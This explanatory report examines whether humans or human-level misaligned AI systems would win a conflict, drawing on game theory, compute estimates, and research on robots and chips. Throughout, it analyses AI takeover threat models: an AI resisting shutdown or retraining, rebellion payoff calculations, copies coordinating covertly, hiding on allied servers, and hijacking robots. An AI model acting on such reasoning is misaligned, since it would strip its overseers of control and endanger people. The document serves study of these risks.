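# Who would win a conflict between humans and AI systems of comparable ability?

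## The question and its terms

A conflict between humans and AI systems of comparable ability is a hypothetical war in which people fight machines that reason, plan and act about as well as people do. The machines have their own goals, which require resources or a freedom from control that people are unwilling to grant. Most writing on the subject asks how likely such a war is or how to prevent it, while this report asks the narrower question of who would win.

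The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), describes AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically (anticipate what other agents will do and plan around it), and have roughly human-level power. He defines war as any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for a goal, so it need not involve armies or borders. The sides might fight over control of large parts of the internet, or loosely coordinated AI systems might wage a guerrilla campaign inside a weak state.

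*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the conflict could start without malice on either side. In its example, a company owns an AI system whose goals overlap 40 percent with its own, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap 80 percent. The company therefore has good reason to switch off or retrain the old system. The system cannot achieve its goal once it is off, so it has good reason to resist. If it does, the government steps in on the company's side. The system is then in conflict with everyone who would back the company, which may be nearly everyone.

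### Three questions in one

"Who would win?" combines three questions: whether the conflict would have a winner, whether anyone could predict that winner, and whether, if the AI systems prevailed, that would be a victory or only something that had happened to people.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A raffle always has a winner, but nobody can predict who it will be. Two evenly matched chess players may well draw, so asking only which of them will win leaves out a possible result. A flood can drive everyone out of a town, but people don't say that the flood won.

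Formal work on the subject tends to fix one of these answers by assumption. Goldstein treats war as a "costly lottery" in which the victor takes all the disputed resources, minus whatever the fighting destroyed, so every war has a winner and a draw is impossible. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that an AI that turns on its human overseers always succeeds. That is a fair simplification for Saklakov's purpose, which is to work out when an AI would choose to fight, but it is not a forecast of who would win.

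### The two sides and their goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. Salib and Goldstein take theirs from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They add that neither the term "AGI" nor talk of an AI's "goals" implies consciousness. They use "goals" to mean only that an AI's actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI may be poorly suited to describing the systems that would be dangerous.

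An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it affects. Theorists disagree about whether this comes in degrees. For Saklakov a system is misaligned if its reward function (the rule that scores outcomes for it) contains no penalty for harming or disempowering people, and aligned if that penalty is so large that rebellion could never pay. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a sliding scale instead. The AI's payoff is

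$$u_A = (1-\alpha)\,G + \alpha\,u_H,$$

where $G$ is how much of its own goal it achieves, $u_H$ is how well people are doing, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no care for people at all) to 1 (perfect alignment). The sliding scale seems the better fit for a war, since an AI with some care for people loses something of its own when it hurts them, and may fight less hard or settle sooner.

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as one player each, the way game theorists have long modelled nation-states. They add that it makes sense to describe millions of copies of one AI system as a single decision-maker if the copies share identical goals and can coordinate. Goldstein is less strict about the AI side, which could be a lone agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, corporation or government of AI systems that differ from one another.

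In practice each side may split, and each may recruit helpers from the other. Mohseni gives an example in which a small group of people controls something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. That group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while the rest of humanity needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. If some people do well and most do badly, it is hard to call the result a win or a loss for "the human side".

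(Conflict could also arise with no misalignment at all. If two hostile groups of people each had a perfectly obedient AI, the AI systems would fight each other. But that is a war between people with new weapons, and a different question.)

### What counts as winning

A side's chance of victory is the probability that it wins if the two sides fight. Goldstein writes this as $p$ for one side and $1-p$ for the other. In his model, a side's power is its chance of victory.

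A small change to Saklakov's model shows how much the AI's decision depends on its chance of winning. Take an AI that values each step of future operation 1 percent less than the step before it and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at every step. If it cooperates, it can expect the equivalent of about 50.25 steps of work. If it seizes control and cannot fail, it gets 99 steps' worth minus whatever it loses in the fight, so rebellion is the better choice unless those losses exceed about 49 steps. Now suppose, as Saklakov does not, that rebellion succeeds only half the time and that failure means shutdown. The 99 steps become 49.5, slightly less than the AI would get by cooperating, even if the fight itself did no damage. Raising the risk of shutdown to 2 percent per step would favor rebellion again. So at even odds, the AI's choice can depend on small differences that would hardly matter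 if it were certain of winning.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. It is tempting to think of war this way, but most theorists of human–AI conflict do not. Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves, to attack or to ignore the other, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
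| Humans ignore | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The total payoff is 6,000 under peace, 5,000 when only one side attacks, and 2,000 when both do, so the game is not zero-sum. The figures are arbitrary, and only their order matters. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). So both attack, and each ends up with a third of what it would have had under peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

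The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig prefers a different game, the stag hunt or assurance game. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in his proposal, each player gains more from mutual cooperation than from dominating the other. If he is right, even the winner of a war would have been better off without it.

Under this report's working definition, a side wins if it can impose its terms on the other. Some models use a stricter definition. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack aims to disempower or destroy the opponent permanently, because an opponent who keeps some strength may regroup and strike back. The working definition also covers a limited war, which a side fights to get better terms in a later settlement. It applies whether or not the winner wanted anything or could enjoy having won. Those issues are covered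 under the question about machine victory.

A war between the two sides could end in at least five ways.

- Destruction of one side. For people this means extinction or something close to it. For the machines it means the deletion of every working copy, which is hard if a system has already spread copies of itself across the internet.
- Subjection. The loser survives on the winner's terms. People who retrained a rebellious AI, or kept it under total control, would have subjected it. For the reverse case Mohseni offers the comparison of domesticated animals, and it is not a comforting one: the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by most of its size once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.
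- Division of control. Each side holds part of the world and neither commands the other. Goldstein imagines a state for AI systems in a place like Antarctica, or one that grows out of a successful AI revolt in a weak country.
- Stalemate. Neither side can finish the other, and the fighting drags on or peters out with nothing settled.
- Mutual ruin. The war destroys so much that neither side is left able to impose anything.

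If one side is destroyed or subjected, the other has clearly won in the working sense, provided it can still impose terms. Stalemate and mutual ruin have no winner. Division is harder to judge, since a side that fought for half the world and got it has arguably won, and so has an opponent who only wanted to keep the other half. Public worry concentrates on destruction and subjection, with humanity as the loser. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* describes the common fear as an AGI that subjugates or eradicates humanity, though the essay goes on to question the premise.

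One side can subjugate the other without a battle. Mohseni points out that a weaker party judges a deal against what would happen if talks failed, which may be much worse than its life before the stronger party arrived. It may therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves it worse off than if the two had never met.

### Why only the middle range is hard

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system no matter how much its goals conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which its operators could turn off instantly. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. The winner is obvious in both cases. A wide range of systems falls in between, roughly human-level "with large error bars in both directions". These systems have some chance of escaping human control but also run a real risk if they try.

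Goldstein remarks that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side has less to lose from conflict as the gap in power grows. The ants pose no risk to the humans, so there are no odds to weigh. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) imagines the opposite case, in which an AGI and humanity are each vulnerable to the other, and argues that this could lead to all-out war.

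Where exactly does the middle range stop? Mohseni's model suggests an answer, and it runs through leverage rather than intelligence as such. Suppose that the AI cares nothing for people. They can still hold two things over it: its dependence on what they supply, $1-\theta$, and the damage they could do if bargaining failed, $\gamma$, both measured as fractions of what the AI could produce at full strength with all the world's resources. Let $x_h$ be the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. The AI will agree to leave them more than that only if

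$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

As an invented example, if people need a tenth of everything, an AI that would lose 8 percent of its output without them and expects 5 percent damage from a conflict might still settle, but one that needs nothing from them and expects the same damage would not. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage, the AI's need for people and the damage they can do, fade as AI grows more capable. He gives reasons for this assumption but does not derive it from the model. If people could keep the potential damage large, they could still compete with much more intelligent machines.

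Others expect AI to pass right through the range of comparable ability. In an interview about the war film *The Creator*, BBC Science Focus asked Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, about humanity's chances. "I mean, could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" he answered, laughing. He added that the top grandmasters cannot remotely compete with the best chess programs, and that machines pulled ahead quickly. A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the forum LessWrong compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate.

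Scharre was talking about machines smarter than people, so his comparison does not show who would win at parity, where neither side has a clear overall advantage. It does raise doubts about how long parity would last. Chess is weak evidence on that point, because machines fighting a war would need their own factories and electricians, which a chess program does not need to win a game.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that even a superintelligent AI might gain by leaving lower-value tasks to people while it did something more valuable, and would then lose something by destroying them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from a misaligned AI that is already stronger than humanity and analyzes when it would trade rather than steal. If people can move between rival AIs, for example, the local AI has reason to limit what it takes. People who were outmatched might therefore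 avoid ruin, but they would be hoping for good terms rather than victory.

### Who works on the question

Philosophers such as Goldstein and Totschnig have written much of the work that addresses this question directly, along with legal scholars and a few economists. They draw mainly on game theory and the study of war, especially Thomas Schelling's 1960s books on strategy and the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off.

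Designers of policy exercises take a practical approach to the question. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a government response. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, has run hundreds of such simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. A workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or something stronger arriving within five years.

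## What it means for people and machines to be comparable

"Comparable ability" describes how one person compares with one AI system, but wars are fought between groups. Even if each AI system were only as capable as each person, the outcome would also depend on how many there were on each side, how fast they could move, whether they all obeyed one command and how long their fuel would last.

The two sides in a human–AI war would differ in more than individual skill. AI systems could think faster than people and copy themselves, while people have hands and run the power stations. People would also have AI systems of their own. Equal individual skill would therefore make the sides evenly matched only if these differences happened to cancel out, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

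### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that even machines of human-level ability could defeat all of humanity. He defined defeat as killing, enslaving or confining everyone. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly worried about machines vastly more intelligent than people, which might invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky considered what would happen if AI systems tried to defeat humanity, not whether they would want to.

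His example begins around 2036, when a company builds a single AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system, or training it, takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing power each would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed $10^{30}$ FLOP for training and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second for running one copy. Once training is over, the same amount of computing power could run one copy for

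$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years},$$

or, more usefully, 300 million copies for a year each.

That many copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might reach the billions. If each had the skills of a well-paid scientist or programmer, their combined economy could grow at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if the attackers were no cleverer than people on Earth.

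He assumes from the outset that the AI systems coordinate against people. His argument also holds only if the copies exist in such numbers, survive attempts to switch them off and can get things done in the physical world.

The estimate of 300 million copies is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, so using her figure and changing nothing else would leave about 30 million copies, which is still over ten times the size of the US armed forces. He notes that adopting all of her central estimates would raise the number of copies but also make the date later.

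Later in 2022, another writer tried to turn the argument into a scenario for 2036 and concluded that it left out geopolitics. By 2036, the United States and China would have spent fourteen years competing for chips, raw materials and territory, each afraid of what the other would do with a monopoly on human-level AI. The first to build it might keep that monopoly for only six months to two years. Under that pressure, governments would probably put the AI copies to work on mines, drones and surveillance rather than on the profitable research Karnofsky had in mind. They might also build fortified research sites with their own power supplies, which would make excellent bases for a rebellious AI. The writer still found an AI takeover plausible, even without hundreds of millions of copies.

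Rivalry between states could help either side. It would make it harder for people to fight together, but it would also divide the machines among owners with strong reasons to keep them apart.

The same writer at first claimed that $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost much more than the world's net wealth, which the text gave as about 100 trillion dollars. A reader checked the division and found that, at the writer's own 2021 price of one dollar per $10^{17}$ FLOP, the cost is 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of that wealth. The corrected text compares the 10 trillion with a net wealth of 510 trillion and a yearly world output of 100 trillion.

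This makes the project possible, though still enormous. The writer also mentions that the price of computing seems to halve every two and a half to four years. If that continued until 2036, the cost would fall to between about 150 and 750 billion dollars. For comparison, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) that capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

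### How many copies could run now

Several people have since estimated how many AI workers existing hardware could run. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 80 million workers.

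But a token from GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers can do only tasks that AI can already do. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

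The conversion from tokens to people also provides a check on Karnofsky's figure of 300 million. One commenter on his essay noted that the computing power used to train a language model can afterwards generate roughly as much text as the model learned from, give or take a factor of ten. If a model learns from 100 trillion tokens and a person thinks 240,000 tokens per day, that computing power could produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million people thinking every day for a year, nearly 300 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure. Since the supply of human writing is limited, the number of copies per training run may be limited too. The commenter acknowledged that this limit might not apply to a model that learned from simulations, which can supply endless new material. A company could also run copies on more computing power than it used for training.

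Other estimates start from money or from chips. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post on 01.me, works partly from what customers pay AI companies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates what a single leading company could run by the end of 2027. *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes an October 2026 calculation by Jason Li of how many agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) the supply of memory chips could support at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a figure for one of its internal platforms.

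| Source | What the number refers to | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | copies of the first human-level system, for a year each, around 2036 | 300 million |
| Denain and colleagues | workers OpenAI could deploy in 2025, on tasks AI could already do | 7 million |
| 01.me | AI workers worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| AI 2027 | copies at one company by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
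| Epoch AI | agents on the most advanced models, using memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million |
| Anthropic | agents running at once on one internal platform, September 2026 | about 30,000 |

Only the last row counts agents at work. The other rows estimate how many agents hardware or money could support. These estimates are also rough. The blogger's total for the whole world is slightly smaller than what Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI alone about half a year earlier.

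The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. It grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In a study for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. The blogger Milkweed calculated in *Compute as People* that if prices fell tenfold each year, computing power that could replace 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers in 2025 could replace all of them in 2027. Milkweed's estimate for early 2026 was only 0.7 percent, so growth may have been slower, possibly because users move to larger and more expensive models as the old ones get cheap.

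Li's range for 2027 equals 0.7 to 3.4 percent of the world's working-age population. With efficient open models instead of the most advanced ones, he gets billions of agents. An estimate of hundreds of millions of AI workers therefore no longer seems extravagant, and there may be that many before 2036. The newer estimates don't establish the rest of Karnofsky's premise, that each worker can do whatever a person at a computer can do and that they all want the same thing.

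### Speed and copying

AI 2027 projects that its million AI copies would use only 6 percent of one company's computing power. At 50 times human speed, a million copies do as much thinking as 50 million people. They would also finish some work sooner than 50 million people could, because adding people does not speed up steps that must happen in sequence. A plan that takes a human staff forty hours would take one copy 48 minutes, so the copy could revise its plan dozens of times before its human opponents finished a first draft.

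Fast thinking does much less for physical work. Suppose that half the time in a military campaign goes on thinking and the other half on moving and building things. If thinking becomes 50 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole campaign speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/50} \approx 1.96,$$

so it takes about half as long as before. Even infinitely fast thought would only bring the factor up to 2. An attack that took place entirely inside computers would have no such limit, which is one reason to expect machines to prefer that kind of fighting.

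People need about two decades to raise and train an engineer or an officer, but an AI side could copy its best one onto any suitable chip. Losing a copy would do it little harm as long as others survived. Denain and colleagues add that millions of AI workers who shared what each learned on the job would build up knowledge much faster than people do.

Identical copies of an AI system share the same faults. A trick that deceives one copy may deceive them all, whereas any large human army contains people who would see through it, and probably some who would object to the resulting order. Each copy also needs a chip and a power supply to think, which human soldiers do not.

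### Whether the copies would act together

The usual reason to expect copies of one AI system to cooperate is that they would be nearly identical, so each would know how the others think. This is plausible for exact copies that have just started running. But developers adjust AI systems for different jobs, and copies that keep learning from their work could come to differ in their knowledge and perhaps their goals. AI systems from different companies might have little in common to begin with.

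One commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that whatever lets AI systems trust one another would probably also help people watch them. Karnofsky had suggested that the systems might coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. The commenter asked what would stop a person from posing as an AI and asking about the plans, and whether the people overseeing the systems would also see the mailboxes.

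Karnofsky had already told the same commenter that good oversight of AI should not be taken for granted, and that his essay claimed only that AI systems could defeat humanity if they were aimed at that goal. This is a fair answer, but it leaves his conclusion conditional. A population of that size would threaten civilization if it coordinated, but the essay gives little reason to think a real population would be likely to do so.

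Even machines that agreed about their goals would have to organize themselves. The 2036 scenario gives the example of a manager who suddenly receives a million new staff and must find them job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way of not undoing each other's work. Phil Trammell wrote in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress in AI research by millions of virtual researchers may be limited by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. Some wartime jobs, such as watching thousands of camera feeds, are easy to divide, but deciding how to respond to what the cameras show is harder to split up.

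The AIs would also need to agree on when to act. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the eve of a revolution, whose members mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to rise together. Another commenter thought waiting would be risky, because people who know how to build one such AI will soon build others, any of which might have different goals and defeat the first. An AI that acts early avoids those rivals but has to fight people before it has gathered much strength.

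People also have trouble acting together, as the 2036 scenario shows, but they start with working armies, governments and chains of command, and they can discuss their plans openly.

### AI systems on the human side

Different companies and governments own AI systems, so a rebellion by some of them might meet resistance from the rest. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them, because then only the total number and resources of each side matter. But this again assumes that AI systems coordinate. If some stay loyal to their owners, they count toward the human total.

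Computing power that rebelling AI systems don't control could count for a lot. Josh You estimated that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If every system at all three companies had rebelled at once, the rest of the world would still have had two to four times as much computing power as the rebels. This somewhat overstates the human advantage, because much of the remaining hardware was not running the most advanced models and its owners might not have lent it to a common defence. Josh You also thinks the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years.

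It would matter more whether people could tell which of their AI systems were loyal. If they could not, they might have to switch off the loyal ones along with the rest, and fight with tools much slower than their opponents. Karnofsky expects something close to this. Once AI systems around the world began working with a rebel base, people could shut down those they caught, but they might get very little use out of their own servers and robots.

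### The uneven abilities of present systems

These comparisons mean little unless an individual machine is about as capable as a person, but the systems of 2026 are far better than people at some things and worse at others.

Mathematics is the clearest case of the first kind. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best systems apart. Persuasion is another strength, which matters for a side that needs human helpers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective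 as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Long, loosely defined work is harder for AI systems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office. None met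 its standard for an employee.

A system that can solve nearly any mathematics problem but cannot hold down an office job is comparable to people only on some average of the two tasks. Nobody has worked out how to weight such tasks for a war, and the weights would change as each side tried to fight where the other is weak. Machines might fight inside computer networks, for example, and people in places where someone has to improvise repairs by hand. Two sides that are equal on average could therefore be very unequal in the actual fighting.

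### Human judgement in war

Judgement is the ability that people most often claim only humans have. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay defended a version of this claim in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgement, which is deciding what outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. When prediction gets easier, the things used with it become more valuable, just as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar. For military AI, those things are good data and sound judgement. Both are scarce in war, because the enemy hides and falsifies information and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war.

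Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in its online journal War Room against the belief that human intuition gives people an inherent advantage over AI. They see this belief as the foundation of the US policy of keeping a human in the loop. They argue that no test could count against the belief if it rests on a special spiritual status for human beings. If it rests instead on gut feelings that evolved over millennia, they say, its defenders have to account for how often those feelings mislead people.

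Expert intuition is a more serious candidate. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and pilots, and found that the experienced ones match a new situation to others they remember and often settle on a good course of action almost at once. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, found that crude statistical methods predicted outcomes as well as clinical experts did, or better. Gerras and Hill use Daniel Kahneman's work to explain when each result should hold. Kahneman thought that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn, the expert gets repeated practice, and feedback is quick and clear. A firefighter may have all of this, but a commander seldom does. Commanders who judge badly may also die before they can learn from it, whereas an AI could more easily survive its mistakes.

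The same conditions are also difficult for machines. Statistical methods do well when there are records of many similar cases, but there are no records of a war between people and AI systems. Gerras and Hill point out that newer systems can learn from very few examples, but they give no example from combat. They conclude that military researchers should treat human superiority as a theory to test, and they allow that expert intuition may turn out to be a real advantage.

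The two pairs mean partly different things by judgement. Gerras and Hill mean quick recognition of what is going on, while Goldfarb and Lindsay mean deciding what to want. Deciding what to want is a human contribution as long as AI is a tool that predicts things for people. A misaligned AGI would not need people to tell it what to want, so people would largely lose this advantage against it. The shortage of good data would remain a problem for both sides.

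### Bodies, power and chips

AI systems have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money to buy whatever else they needed. He also considers the simplest human response, switching off the servers. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, and that people who saw the danger clearly could shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. But he expects a large population of AI systems to find somewhere safe, such as property held by human allies. From there they might grow until people hesitated to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today.

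Karnofsky calls all this speculative, and his evidence is mostly that computer security is poor. That makes it believable that some copies would survive. But surviving in hiding is far from winning, and a hidden population could not use much electricity or order many chips without somebody noticing.

AI systems would be particularly vulnerable to a loss of chip supplies. Epoch AI analysed the supply chain and found that every advanced AI chip needs processor dies from the most modern production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging that joins them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, by value, in 2025. People run the plants that make these parts and the power stations that supply the data centres, and people repair both. If a war cut off any one of the three inputs, the machine population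 could hardly grow, although existing chips would keep working until they failed.

Two commenters on Karnofsky's essay disagreed about how long machines could manage without people. One argued that an AI that had got rid of humanity would need to keep up something like the economy of a small city, with power plants, fuel deliveries, a robot factory and spares of everything in case of a hurricane. This commenter thought that running such a place would take at least many thousands of human-shaped robots, that a million would probably be enough, and that current robots were still very far from being able to do it. The other replied that the machines could run for a long time on what people left behind, and that with enough old chips and scrap metal, it would not matter if they took 30 years to make their first new chip.

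Both were imagining the time after a victory. During the war, the machines would have to keep their power stations running while people tried to destroy them, so the first commenter's list is probably too short.

The spread of robots could change this. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AGI could control the robots that people have already bought. Millions are in use, including drones and self-driving cars, and projections for this decade have them far outnumbering the US federal workforce, including soldiers. If many robots shared a weakness, an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from commanding an army without having to build one. Most of the paper's examples involve a hostile state or a criminal group, but it also includes a misaligned AGI among those that might launch a coordinated attack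 on ports, roads and other infrastructure.

The number of robots is a poor measure of an army's strength, because some robots, such as hijacked vacuum cleaners, would be of little use in a fight. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. Onboard computing matters because the robot would not depend on a distant server that people could switch off. The market for humanoid robots is still young, and the paper describes many unsolved problems in building AI models to control them.

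More capable robots would also make people more dependent on machines. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work before an attack, too few trained people might be left to restore services afterwards. In Mohseni's terms, robots that can do an electrician's job lower the AI's dependence on people, $1-\theta$, while people's dependence on the AI rises as electricians retire without successors.

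Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest several ways to keep attackers from using robots. Designers could give each robot only the abilities its job requires. Regulators could ban AGI from robot controllers, or allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Most of these rules would make robots less useful to buyers, who want the same mobility and dexterity that make a robot worth hijacking. The researchers found few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the danger everywhere at no economic cost.

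## Whether a contest between equals must have a winner

Even if the differences between people and machines did cancel out, so that the two sides were evenly matched, their war might not end in a draw, and it might be possible to predict the winner. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has examples of both.

A contest can be certain to have a winner even if nobody can predict who it will be, as in a raffle. It is a separate question whether perfect play settles the result, meaning that a player who makes no mistakes can force that result whatever the opponent does.

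### What perfect play settles

Zermelo's theorem, the basic result about perfect play, is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. It covers two-player games that must end after a limited number of moves, in which the players take turns, both see everything and chance plays no part. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) states that in every such game either the first player has a winning strategy, the second player has one, or both have unbeatable strategies. A strategy here is a complete plan, with a move for every situation that could arise. A winning strategy guarantees its user a better result than the opponent's, and an unbeatable one guarantees a result at least as good.

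The usual proof works backwards from the final positions, each marked as a win for one player or a draw. One move earlier, the player whose turn it is will choose the best marked position they can move to, so the earlier position gets the same mark as the one they choose. Because the game is finite, repeating this step eventually marks the starting position.

Amir and Evstigneev use a shorter argument. Either the first player can force a win or not. If so, there is an opening move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on until the first player wins. If not, then for every opening move there is a reply, and so on, such that the second player does not lose. Repeating the argument with the players exchanged gives the theorem.

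Zermelo himself proved something narrower. Schwalbe and Walker found in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) that most modern versions of the theorem are only partly related to his paper. He asked how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and he left open whether the starting position in chess is a winning one, as Crooked Timber's *Trembling hands* (2004) points out.

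That question is still open because the theorem does not show which of the three cases a game falls under. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues answered it for checkers in 2007, showing that neither side can force a win. Two perfect players would therefore draw every game, though ordinary players often beat each other. Chess is far too large to solve the same way.

The board game Hex cannot end in a draw. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A player can completely block the other only by connecting their own two sides, so exactly one player has succeeded when the board is full. By Zermelo's theorem, one of the two players therefore has a winning strategy.

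Around 1949 the mathematician John Nash showed that it must be the first player who has a winning strategy in Hex, using an argument now called strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. If the strategy called for the hexagon that the extra stone already occupied, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would also win. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

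The argument doesn't show how to play. By 2016, computers had completely solved Hex only on boards up to nine by nine, and the usual board is eleven by eleven. So nobody knows how a game between two perfect players would go on the usual board, even though the winner is known.

Many Hex players use a rule that lets the second player swap sides after seeing the opening move. One side must have a winning position at that point, and the second player can take it. The rule therefore gives the theoretical win to the second player instead of the first, without changing either player's ability. If a war between people and machines resembled Hex, equal ability would matter less than who moved first and what the other side could do in response.

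### Equal players and equal expectations

Zermelo's theorem no longer holds when players choose at the same time. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) observes that somebody always wins, yet neither player has a winning strategy. Either player would lose to an opponent who guessed their choice.

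The remedy is to choose at random, with fixed probabilities for each option, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Mixed strategies restore a definite answer, although the answer is now an average. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) gives the result, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let the table $A$ hold the first player's payoff for each pair of choices in a zero-sum game, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose. Then

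$$\max_x \min_y\; x\cdot Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x\cdot Ay.$$

The left side is the best average result the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. The two are equal, and this number is called the value of the game.

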